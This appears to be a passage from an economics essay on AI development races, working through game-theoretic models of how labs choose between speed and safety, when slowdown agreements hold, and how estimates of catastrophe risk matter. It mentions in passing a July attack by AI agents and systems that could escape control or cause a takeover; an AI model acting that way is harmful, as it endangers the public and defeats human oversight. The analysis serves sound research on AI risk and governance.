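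A better case for Tan's pessimism is about timing. If both states expect AGI to become valuable enough to justify the risk, each will want to deploy just before the other does, and both can keep moving their dates earlier until they want to deploy now. Tan doesn't model this sequence; the thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment.

The model also leaves out one effect of warning shots. A disaster that everyone sees can make each side more confident that the other will stop, and that confidence is what the parties in a stag hunt lack. The July attack by OpenAI's agents helped prompt Amodei's call for a slowdown, but so far it has changed what executives say more than what their companies do.

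Tan's result depends on the follower getting almost nothing. If the follower got 40% of the value, the lower bound of the suicide region would rise from 20 to 100, and the fear of coming second would no longer push a state to deploy AGI worth 100.

### Whether AI markets are winner-take-all

So far, followers in the AI market have arrived quickly. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares two Chinese models that came close to the frontier. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific reasoning. It cost $2.19 per million output tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill), against $60 for o1-preview. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked third on a composite index of capabilities. It cost $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but was less than half as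 fast.

Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence, that the leading models and companies changed often, and that no model dominated across uses. In a 2026 journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimated that the price of a given level of intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold in total. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), cheap rivals can hold down a leader's prices even if no customer leaves, because customers could leave.

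It is less clear how easily customers could switch. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that new models win most of their users within weeks and that applications often use several models at once. The data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many companies' models side by side, so its customers probably switch more readily than most. Demirer and colleagues, who used data from Microsoft's cloud service as well as OpenRouter, found that more firms were trying several models but most still concentrated their use on one.

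Switching between AI models takes work even when they are equally capable, because a business has to adapt its prompts, safeguards and automated workflows, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) explains. Software that routes requests among models may reduce that work over time (*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) gives examples), while AI services that store a customer's history make leaving harder. Without some difficulty in switching, there would be no advantage to arriving first. In the extreme case that *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes, customers can switch at no cost, and providers compete on price until none of them makes a profit.

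Investors seem to expect established companies to keep some of the prize. Around the time Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, futures tied to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 1.8% and 5%, while shares in the rival Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%. Taboga attributes the difference to the bigger companies' other advantages, such as distribution, computing capacity and customers' trust. Other news moved markets in the same days, so the figures are only suggestive. But Moonshot AI soon had to stop taking new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all, which fits Taboga's point about computing capacity.

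This is poor evidence for a winner-take-all market but fairly good evidence that speed still pays. If customers adopt new models within weeks, a company that falls several months behind can lose business, though it may win it back later. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of a talk by Fradkin, reports that the average price customers paid stayed roughly flat while the price of a given level of intelligence fell, which suggests that many spent the savings on better models. Gan's model, in which a year's head start helps a great deal without deciding the contest, fits such a market much better than Tan's, in which the follower gets nothing.

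However, today's prices are weak evidence of what arriving first would be worth once AI does most of the work of building its successor. DeepSeek and Moonshot caught up with leaders whose research still depended heavily on people. If a better model speeds up its owner's research, a lead of a few months could grow before anyone closes it. States also have military reasons to want to be first, which token prices don't measure.

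## Count the competitors and measure the gaps between them

Gan's 75% chance of catastrophe is for a race among three labs that start even. The number of labs and whether one is ahead affect both the speed of the race and the prospects for a slowdown.

### How the number of competitors changes the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in "doom", a catastrophe that hits everyone. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

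A small model with invented numbers shows where such a cutoff can come from. Suppose *N* equal firms each spend a share *x* of their budget on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of building AGI first equals its share of all the spending on speed. The firm that gets there first causes a disaster with probability *p* = 0.3 + 0.3*x*. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and every firm loses 100 if there is a disaster.

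A firm that moves a little money from safety to speed gains in one way and loses in another:

- It is more likely to be first. Its chance rises by (*N* − 1)/(*N*²*x*) per unit of *x*. Winning instead of losing is worth 100(1 − *p*), because a disaster costs the firm 100 whoever causes it.
- If it does come first, which happens one time in *N*, its AGI is more dangerous. The chance of disaster rises by 0.3 per unit of *x*, and a disaster costs the winner both the prize and the damage, or 200.

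In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

100(1 − *p*)(*N* − 1)/(*N*²*x*) = 0.3 × 200/*N*

Solving for *x* gives 7(*N* − 1)/(9*N* − 3).

| Firms | Share spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Expected value of building AGI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 44% | 12 |
| 3 | 58% | 47.5% | 5 |
| 5 | 67% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | −3 |

The last column is 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which reaches zero when *p*, the chance of disaster, is 50%, so the cutoff is five firms. Firms move faster when there are more of them because each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters. As the number of firms *N* grows, the expected loss from skimping on safety falls in proportion to 1/*N*, and the gain from speed falls more slowly.

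A firm beyond the cutoff stays in because leaving would hardly make it safer. If one of ten firms quit, it would give up expected winnings of about 5, and the other nine would still run a nearly 52% risk of catastrophe. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it might as well keep trying to win. This is Tan's suicide region, except that here extra competitors push firms into it.

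On either side of the cutoff, an agreement can be worth having and still be unstable. With three firms racing, each has an expected payoff of −30, because it bears the whole risk and wins only a third of the time. If all three limited their spending on speed to 10%, the risk would fall to 33% and each firm's payoff would rise to about −11. But a firm that broke the agreement and spent 30% would raise its payoff to 0.

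The cutoff also affects what a limit on resources would do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the cutoff. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer, because firms spend part of the extra on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore make a race between two or three firms more dangerous.

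### A new lab with its own computers

Gan considers a different change, in which each additional lab brings its own computing power. The hurdle is still the amount by which a month of delay must cut the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept the delay.

| Labs | Hurdle per month | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
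| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The hurdle rises as labs are added because each lab counts a smaller fraction of the total danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. With four labs, each already puts everything into research except the 5% that Gan reserves for safety, so adding a fifth lab doesn't change the split.

These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each of four labs produces a quarter of it and each of two labs produces half. That assumption is hard to believe if every lab is training its own frontier model, since a newcomer would presumably add to the total.

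Gan therefore also tries fixing each lab's hazard at a third of the three-lab total. With the same prize, Gan's formula then gives hurdles of 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Labs race hardest when there are three of them, and further entrants make each one slightly more willing to wait. The total risk still rises with every lab from one to five, because more labs are producing it. But whether each lab speeds up when another enters depends on the assumption about hazard, and the early patent-race models also disagreed about this.

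The number of labs also affects what one of them can achieve by slowing alone. The UChicago Harris article says that if one company could convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, when the labs are nearly level and one slows slightly, its rivals slow too only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each lab's existing business. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. The condition always holds for two labs, but with three the prize must be worth more than three times the business, and with four more than eight times.

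Gan's three labs are exactly on the boundary, so if one slows down slightly, the others don't respond. But if one drastically cuts research, to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction from a common rule at the same speed.

The number of firms matters much less if every firm can see at once when another stops. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their limit on how far two firms will go extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it and stop in turn, down to the last firm, which prefers to stop anyway. The argument depends on every step in this chain, and there are more steps when there are more firms.

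### When a small lead settles the race

A company that has fallen behind may not count as a competitor. In 1983, Fudenberg and colleagues studied when a laggard in a patent race gives up. They measured the gap as how much longer the laggard could expect to take than the leader if both spent the same.

In their simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has spent on research. The race would be profitable for one firm but not for two that both stayed to the end. Research loses money at first, but a firm with enough experience does better to stay in, even against a rival. The firm that started earlier will reach that point first and is then certain to stay, which would force its rival out. The rival foresees this and leaves at once, even if it started only a day later and would have had almost as good a chance of winning.

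This extreme result, which they call ε-preemption, holds only if the laggard cannot leapfrog, meaning overtake the leader and become the new favorite. Research in stages allows leapfrogging, because the laggard may get lucky and finish a stage first. Secrecy also allows it, because the laggard can catch up before the leader notices.

For one firm to drop out, the race must also be too costly for both to expect a profit from staying to the end. The AI market looks more like a race in which both could profit and neither would leave, since followers have won customers without ever being first.

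### A race worked backward

The third model in the paper is simple enough to solve with numbers. In each period, a firm can stand still at no cost, walk one step at a cost of 5, or sprint two steps at a cost of 20. The first to reach the finish wins 100. If both reach it in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are level, each has an even chance of winning. Each firm learns what the other did only after the period ends. The rules come from Fudenberg and colleagues, but the costs and prize are invented.

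We can solve such a race by starting near the end. Suppose both firms have two steps left, or both have one. A firm that walked would lose to one that sprinted, so both sprint. Each has an even chance of winning 100 and pays 20, so its expected profit is 30.

Next, suppose the leader has two steps left and the follower has three. The leader can guarantee a win by sprinting, which is worth 80. Walking takes less effort and would be worth 90 if the follower had given up. But if the leader always walked, the follower could sprint and draw level, leaving each with one step to go. That position is worth 30, so the follower would have a net gain of 10 after subtracting the effort of sprinting.

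Each firm therefore has to randomize. In equilibrium the leader walks two thirds of the time, so the follower's expected gain from sprinting is two thirds of 30, minus 20, which is zero. The follower gives up about 85% of the time and sprints the rest, which makes walking and sprinting equally good for the leader. The follower draws level about one time in ten.

Finally, suppose the follower has four steps left. Even if it sprints while the leader walks, it will still be a step behind, and that position is worth nothing to it. So it gives up, and the leader walks to the finish.

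| Gap when the leader has two steps left | Leader | Follower | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sprints | Sprints | 30 | 30 |
| One step | Usually walks | Usually gives up | 80 | 0 |
| Two steps | Walks | Gives up | 90 | 0 |

Fudenberg and colleagues show that a follower two or more steps behind drops out in longer races too. If a race is too long for both firms to research at full speed throughout and still profit, level firms choose their speed at random until one falls behind and drops out. Typically, a burst of costly research is followed by a monopoly that works more slowly. As the periods get shorter, so that firms see each other's moves sooner, a follower one step behind also drops out.

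### Whether a leader slows down

Rivals also try hardest when they are level in other models, but the results for leaders are less reassuring. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) analyzes a race that involves no chance, in which the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is, how efficiently it makes progress and how near the finish it starts. A company with the best model today could therefore actually be behind if a rival can make the same progress for less money.

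When they added uncertainty, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), both sides made more effort as the gap closed, and the leader made more than the follower. (A later experiment with a similar title, *Racing with uncertainty*, gave this theory only limited support.)

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a race with two stages of equal difficulty. They also explain why a firm might enter a race and then leave it. A follower quits if catching up would be worth less to it than the minimum cost of doing so. Large fixed costs make quitting more likely and a large prize makes it less likely, and AI development has both.

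In the model, a firm that has just pulled ahead has a reason to relax, because its rival may ease off or quit, and a reason to hurry, because it is closer to the prize. The leader sped up after completing the first stage in most of the simulations in which the follower stayed in the race, but the follower did not speed up in any of them.

A lead therefore reduces what a developer loses by slowing down, but it doesn't make slowing down likely. In the step race, the leader walks because its rival has dropped out and walking saves money. An AI developer with a discouraged rival might still hurry to profit sooner. But if it cares about safety, it can slow down without anyone's agreement.

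### What the gaps mean for a slowdown

The step race shows why a slowdown is hardest to keep when rivals are level. Suppose two firms each have two steps left and agree to walk. Each would get 40, instead of the 30 each would get if both sprinted. But if one sprinted while the other walked, the sprinter would get 80 and the walker would lose 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the firm that broke the agreement would win the race before the other could respond.

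A leader two steps ahead walks without any agreement, but its lead is too small to let it stop. If it stood still for one period, the follower would sprint and draw level, and the leader's payoff would drop from 90 to 30. A developer that could safely move slowly might therefore still be unable to pause.

The follower gains from that pause. Catching up costs it 20 and puts it in a position worth 30, so a race that was worth nothing to it is now worth 10. If both firms had to pause, the gap would remain and the follower would get nothing. A follower's call for the leader alone to pause is therefore weak evidence that the follower cares about safety. Its willingness to accept a rule that makes it pause too would be better evidence.

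A rule that applies to every developer preserves whatever ranking exists when it starts. Rivals that are level can accept this, but a follower that still hopes to overtake the leader may refuse unless it fears a disaster enough to give up the chance. The best time for an agreement may therefore be when those behind have lost hope of leading, although that is also when the leader needs an agreement least.

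### Followers who copy

All this discouragement depends on catching up being expensive. One objection is that AI developers can copy the leader's work for much less than the leader spent, so they never need to drop out. In Grossman and Shapiro's terms, copying lowers the cost of catching up so much that it is almost always worth paying.

DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 got near the frontier quickly, which supports the objection. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the model it roughly matched. The leading companies also change places often, so they are much closer to level than to the two-step gap at which a follower gives up.

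In Gan's formula for the prize, a lab that finishes four months before two rivals that finish together wins 40% of the time, against 33% with no lead. To win 90% of the time, it would have to finish more than three years ahead, but the whole race takes only 18 months. No lead likely to arise in such a market would therefore make a lab secure. These figures depend on Gan's fitted value for how strongly the prize rewards speed, which nobody has measured.

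Copying has another effect that favors restraint, because a lab gains less by discovering something first if its rivals soon get it too. Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab immediately publishes its findings on capabilities. All the labs then work from one shared frontier, and none can get ahead. Each lab's research also advances that frontier for everyone, so the lab bears the full danger of its own work. In equilibrium, the labs choose the same slow pace that a common rule would set, even without an agreement.

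Real copying falls well short of that. Gan notes that a delayed release gives the first lab a head start for as long as the delay lasts, that labs keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. Followers four months behind are close enough to worry the leaders, but the leaders still have four months to profit from being first. That may be worse for a slowdown agreement than either complete secrecy or complete openness.

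The gap also limits how long the leading labs could slow down by themselves. If they paused and the followers kept their present speed, a four-month gap would close in four months. If the leaders went at half speed, it would close in eight. Followers that rely heavily on copying would take longer, because they would have less to copy and would need their own research to go any further. Followers that already have a research program could take the lead, so an agreement meant to last longer than they need to catch up would have to include them.

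## Weigh the risk of disaster against the gain from speed

A frontier developer that slows down gives up some profit growth but lowers the risk of a disaster that would end its profits. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when slowing down is worthwhile for two competing firms.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only when the frontier is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits for good. The hazard can grow with the frontier's distance above the threshold. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*.

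A firm with capability *X* whose rival has capability *Y* earns profits at the rate *e*^(*aX* − *bY*). Its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Because *a* is larger than *b*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*, which must exceed *a* − *b* to keep the value of the business finite.

### Three regions

If both firms race instead of pacing, each advances faster by 1 − *g*, and their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). When the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), both firms prefer the race and no agreement to pace can last. Threats don't help, because a firm that races forever gets at least its payoff from a joint race, whatever its rival does.

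Suppose one firm is ahead and its rival will race regardless. The rival's capability is the same whether or not the leader slows down, so racing adds (1 − *g*)*a* to the growth of the leader's profits. When the hazard is above that higher figure, the leader would rather slow down for a while, even alone.

| Hazard | Equilibria | Range when *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
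| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Only pacing | Above 1 |

The hazard in the table is what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. A race starting from the threshold has the same value under this constant hazard as under the actual hazard, which may rise.

With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)), or 0.40 for each unit of current profit. Racing is worth 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + 0.9), or about 0.345. Both firms prefer pacing, but pacing and racing are both equilibria.

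(The unit of time is arbitrary. If firms discount at 10% a year, it is 30 years long, the hazard is 3% a year and the cutoffs are about 1.7% and 3.3%.)

In the terms used earlier, the lowest region is a deadlock and the middle one is a stag hunt. There is no prisoner's dilemma, because each firm sees its rival speed up and can respond at once, so neither gains from a breach. If detection is delayed, firms are again tempted to breach. The labs in Gan's model choose their research shares once and can't respond to one another at all, and they would break a common rule even at a 75% risk of catastrophe.

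### Why the leader lets its rival catch up

Suppose the leader is on the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader paces while the follower races. The follower closes the gap in 0.2 units of time, and from then on both pace. With the numbers above, the leader's payoff depends on what the follower does once it has caught up:

| Leader | Follower | Leader's payoff |
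|---|---|---|
| Races | Races and never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Paces until the follower catches up, then races | Races throughout | 0.3396 |
| Paces | Races until it catches up, then paces | 0.3699 |

Slowing down is slightly worse for the leader than racing if the follower always races, because the leader gains a short period of safety but loses its lead. But it is better than racing if the follower will stop racing when the two are level. With these payoffs, the leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the follower will stop.

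The follower races while catching up because it earns more that way and adds no danger, since the danger depends only on the frontier. Going slowly would also be unwise, because the longer the leader has to wait, the less attractive waiting becomes.

A rule that made both firms pace from the start would preserve the gap between them. Per unit of each firm's current profit, that would be worth 0.40 to the leader instead of 0.37, and 0.40 to the follower instead of 0.47. The follower would therefore have an incentive to break the rule, and it could do so without endangering anyone. In this model, the leader loses its lead under the slowdown that enforces itself.

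A leader will give up its lead only if the lead is small. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead does better by racing forever, even though its rival would pace after catching up. Roussel and colleagues also find conditions under which the frontrunner pauses and its rival races, but their frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. A long lead makes restraint easier for a state that expects to keep it while waiting, but harder for a firm that expects to lose it.

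### Starting too far above the threshold

If the frontier is already above the threshold, pacing alone doesn't remove the danger. Evenly matched firms have to pause until safety catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. A leader may race a little further before it pauses for its rival. If the frontier is far enough above the threshold, the lost growth and continued danger during a pause outweigh its benefits.

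How far above the threshold level firms can be and still pause depends on how the hazard rises. If the hazard jumps to 0.9 as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold and stays there, they will pause only if they are less than 0.062 above the threshold, a gap that safety progress closes in about 0.12 units of time. If the hazard starts at zero and climbs steadily, at a slope that gives the same effective hazard of 0.9, the limit is about 0.65. The limit is higher because racing on is much less attractive when every further step adds to the danger.

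Firms have a reason to reach an agreement early. If they wait for proof that their systems are dangerous, safety research may be too far behind for a pause to be worth what they would lose by it.

### The ceiling on a race that everyone can see

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's July paper, stopping is permanent and the hazard ends once both firms have stopped. Firms that see immediately when the other stops never go beyond a certain level of danger, which limits how far the frontier advances.

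Suppose the two firms are equally capable and one considers advancing alone. Advancing would raise its profits at some proportional rate, but the firm would risk losing its whole business at a rate equal to the hazard. The ceiling is the capability level at which the hazard rises to equal the proportional gain in profits.

In one of the paper's examples, the firms share a prize according to how far each has got. If *m* is the rate at which the prize grows with a firm's own capability, and *c* is how strongly a firm's share depends on being ahead, then a firm that is level with its rival gains *m* + *c*/2 by advancing. The hazard starts at *h* and grows exponentially at rate *k*, so the ceiling is

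(1/*k*) ln[(*m* + *c*/2)/*h*]

Fudenberg and Koh use *m* = 0.3, *k* = 0.4 and *h* = 0.2. They set *c* to 1 for a contested prize and to 0 for a prize that is always split evenly.

| | Contested prize | Evenly split prize |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from advancing | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 1.01 |
| Chance of disaster on the way there | 78% | 22% |

A ceiling therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Fudenberg and Koh also derive a floor, a level that the frontier reaches in every equilibrium. For the contested prize, the floor is about 1.9, and the chance of disaster by that point is 44%.

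If the firms could choose a stopping point together, they would choose 1.01 in both cases, because competing for shares adds nothing to their combined profits. But with a contested prize, an agreement to stop there would not hold, because once one firm had stopped for good, the other would gain by continuing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that if stopping were reversible, the threat to resume could support an earlier stop or keep a race going beyond the ceiling.

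The ceiling depends even more on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. Existing AI systems can still be stolen or misused, or escape control. If the hazard stays at its highest level after both firms stop, stopping only prevents it from growing. Firms then stop only if the gain from advancing is less than the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. In the example, with a discount rate of 0.1, that ratio never reaches 0.4. Firms contesting the prize gain 0.8 by advancing, so they never stop, while firms that split it evenly still stop at 1.01.

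Under this assumption, a severe but constant hazard can't end a race, and a uniformly higher hazard prolongs it. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, since firms that already expect a disaster have little future income to protect. In their September model, danger can also persist through a pause, but it fades as safety catches up, so firms have a reason to wait.

### What a disaster would cost the firms

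In both models, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if firms counted any of the wider harm, and the worked case shows by how much.

Suppose the hazard is constant and a firm's loss from a disaster would be *M* times the value of its business under pacing. This loss includes harm to anything else its owners and managers care about, and it grows in proportion to profits. The lower cutoff is then 0.5/*M*, which is 0.25 if the loss is twice the value of the business and 0.05 if it is ten times the value.

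The higher cutoff also falls. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader with *M* = 2 would slow down even if its rival kept racing. In Tan's model, the size of a shared catastrophe made no difference because the rival would deploy anyway. But a leader whose speed sets the hazard can reduce its own risk by slowing down, so the size of its potential loss affects its choice. Tan's reasoning still applies to a firm that is level with a rival determined to race.

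Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who own no part of either firm. If the total harm were 100 times the value of a firm's business, pacing would be better for the public at any hazard above 0.005, but firms that cared only about profits would race at any hazard below 0.5.

### Whether safety keeps advancing

The speed of safety research sets the price of pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, changing *g* alone can produce any of the three outcomes:

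| Speed of safety, *g* | Lower cutoff | Higher cutoff | Equilibria at a hazard of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.9 | Only racing |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Only pacing |

When safety research is slow, pacing is close to a permanent pause, and firms won't accept it. When it is fast, pacing costs them little. (If the hazard grows with distance, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, so racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities.)

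*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) notes that no one has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, so nobody knows the real value of *g*. In Gan's scenario, the final model without added protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as a regulator's limit allows, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, for a total of about 17 months. If rivals allow at most 30 months for all development, and safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the limit and the deadline.

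The assumption that *g* is fixed is also doubtful, because safety research may depend on capability research. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes two ways to learn about a technology's dangers. Developing it further is risky because development can't be undone, and waiting has a downside because people are impatient. With hindsight, the paper calls the 2023 open letter asking for a pause premature, since further scaling taught researchers a great deal.

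Suppose half of safety progress comes from studying more capable systems, so that safety advances at 0.5 while the firms race but only at 0.25 while they pause. Firms that pace can then advance at only a third of full speed, and the lower cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.67. At a hazard of 0.6, the agreement is no longer stable, though it would be if safety research didn't depend on more capable systems.

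A slowdown could also speed up safety research by freeing computing power for it. In Gan's scenario, a lab that devotes 5% of its computing power to safety takes about eight months to halve the hazard, compared with 2.9 months if it devotes all of it. Amodei's case for pacing relies on labs using the time for safety research, and on his view that today's models make that research much more productive than it was a few years ago.

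### When one party thinks the risk is small

As in the earlier example of a race for a prize, one optimistic party can break an agreement. In the worked case, suppose A puts the hazard at 0.9 and B at 0.4. Both value pacing at 0.40, but A values racing at 0.345 and B values it at about 0.417. B therefore breaks any agreement to pace, and A then races as well. A's threat to race in response doesn't deter B, because B prefers a joint race to pacing.

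Pacing can be an equilibrium even if the parties' estimates differ. If B's estimate were 0.6, racing would be worth only 0.385 to it, and pacing would be an equilibrium. The outcome depends on whether the most optimistic party's estimate is above the lower cutoff. Averaging the parties' estimates can hide one that is below the cutoff, since 0.9 and 0.4 average to 0.65, which is well above it.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the firm most optimistic about the risk also determines how far all the firms advance. In a simpler version of that model, advancing always raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.8, and the hazard again starts at 0.2 and grows at 0.4. A firm that knows this stops at 3.47, but a rival that believes the hazard is half as high continues to 5.2. The cautious firm continues too, because stopping alone would leave it behind without making it safer. If the cautious firm is right about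 the hazard, continuing to 5.2 raises the chance of disaster from 78% to 97%.

Estimates of the real risk differ by much more than a factor of two. Gan's low case of 25% comes from the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate for an AI takeover by 2100. If that figure, the 75% of Gan's main case and the 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers each applied to the same 18-month takeoff, the average hazards would be:

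| Chance of catastrophe | Hazard per year |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.92 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.03 |

Suppose racing would make both companies' profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than pacing. The lower cutoff is then 0.10 a year. Companies that put the risk of disaster at 25% or more could keep an agreement to pace, but a company that put it at 10% would break it.

Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as a disaster. Roussel and colleagues observe that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but they use 15% for a wider class of catastrophes that includes a permanent loss of human control. Two parties should check that they are estimating the same event before they conclude that they disagree about the hazard. The wider class is the relevant one for these models because a company would lose its profits in many disasters far short of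 extinction.

An accident that raised B's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore turn a deadlock into a game in which pacing is stable. Evidence can't do this in Tan's model. The accident would have to persuade B, since A already prefers to pace. Taxing risky development is a less reliable remedy for this disagreement. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes fall short when developers hold different beliefs about the risk.

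### When delay adds to the danger

The argument for a slowdown assumes that more time makes development safer. Gan analyzes two sources of danger separately to show when that is true. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, and state hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use. A slower lab takes the same steps, so it faces the same step hazard unless it has learned something in the meantime. But it spends more months at each level of capability, and every month adds state hazard.

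For example, suppose the systems in use carry a hazard of 2% a month, and the danger still to come adds up to a cumulative hazard of 1. At the baseline rate in Gan's scenario, a month of safety research lowers all later hazard by about 8%. A month's pause then adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard and removes about 0.08. If safety research stops during the pause, nothing offsets the added 0.02. A pause also does harm if the remaining hazard is only 0.2, because the research would then remove about 0.016, less than the pause adds.

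Gan finds that delay adds risk in two cases:

- Safety research teaches nothing. Slower development then means longer exposure with no compensating gain, whatever speed the labs start from. Neither the labs nor a common rule designed for their joint benefit would slow down.
- All the danger comes from systems in use, and it is no greater for more capable systems. Waiting to learn more before the next level brings no benefit, because the next level is no more dangerous than this one. This holds even if safety research is making steady progress.

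A shorter takeoff weakens the case for delay without reversing it. When labs racing at full speed take 18 months, the knowledge gained in an extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.108, and the longer exposure raises it by 0.026. If they take nine months and the total risk is still 75%, the gain from knowledge is almost the same, at 0.110, but exposure adds 0.064 because each month is more dangerous. The net reduction in hazard from a month of delay is then little more than half as large.

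All of these results include only the danger before the labs finish, on the assumption that a highly capable AI still under human control could help keep its successors safe. That assumption favors speed, because if the finished systems remained dangerous, hurrying would replace months of exposure to weaker systems with months of exposure to stronger ones.

The terms of a pause therefore have to cover more than capability research. The AI Futures Project lists one option in which a lab would use all its computing power to serve customers during a pause. That would stop new capability advances, but existing systems would stay in heavy use while dedicated safety research stopped. Gan's alternative moves the freed computing power into safety research, and the only effect on customers during the pause is that they wait for better models.

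## Find out what each party knows of its rivals' capabilities

In most of the race models discussed so far, each developer knows how advanced its rivals are. Real developers can see the AI systems their rivals release, but not the ones they have not released. Giving developers more information about their rivals' capabilities could ease a race or intensify it, depending on what they learn.

### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

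*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will work without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Going from full safety to none therefore raises a team's score as much as one more unit of capability.

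If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *E*, where *E* is the enmity between teams. A disaster leaves everyone with 0. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the assumption Katzke and Futerman criticized.

Each team chooses its safety once, without seeing what the others choose. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases.

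In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *sE*. But the cut also lowers its payoff by ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*nE*), and if that is more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

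In the second case, each team knows only its own capability *x*. Similar reasoning gives a safety level of *s* = *x*/(1 + *E*(*n* − 1)), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 20%, and a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 80%.

In the third case, everyone's capability is public, and only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the gap between them and *s* the leader's safety. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would make winning worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *E*)*s*. The second team does at least as well by letting the leader win when *s* is no higher than Δ/*E*. The leader therefore chooses a safety of Δ/*E*, or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity *E*.

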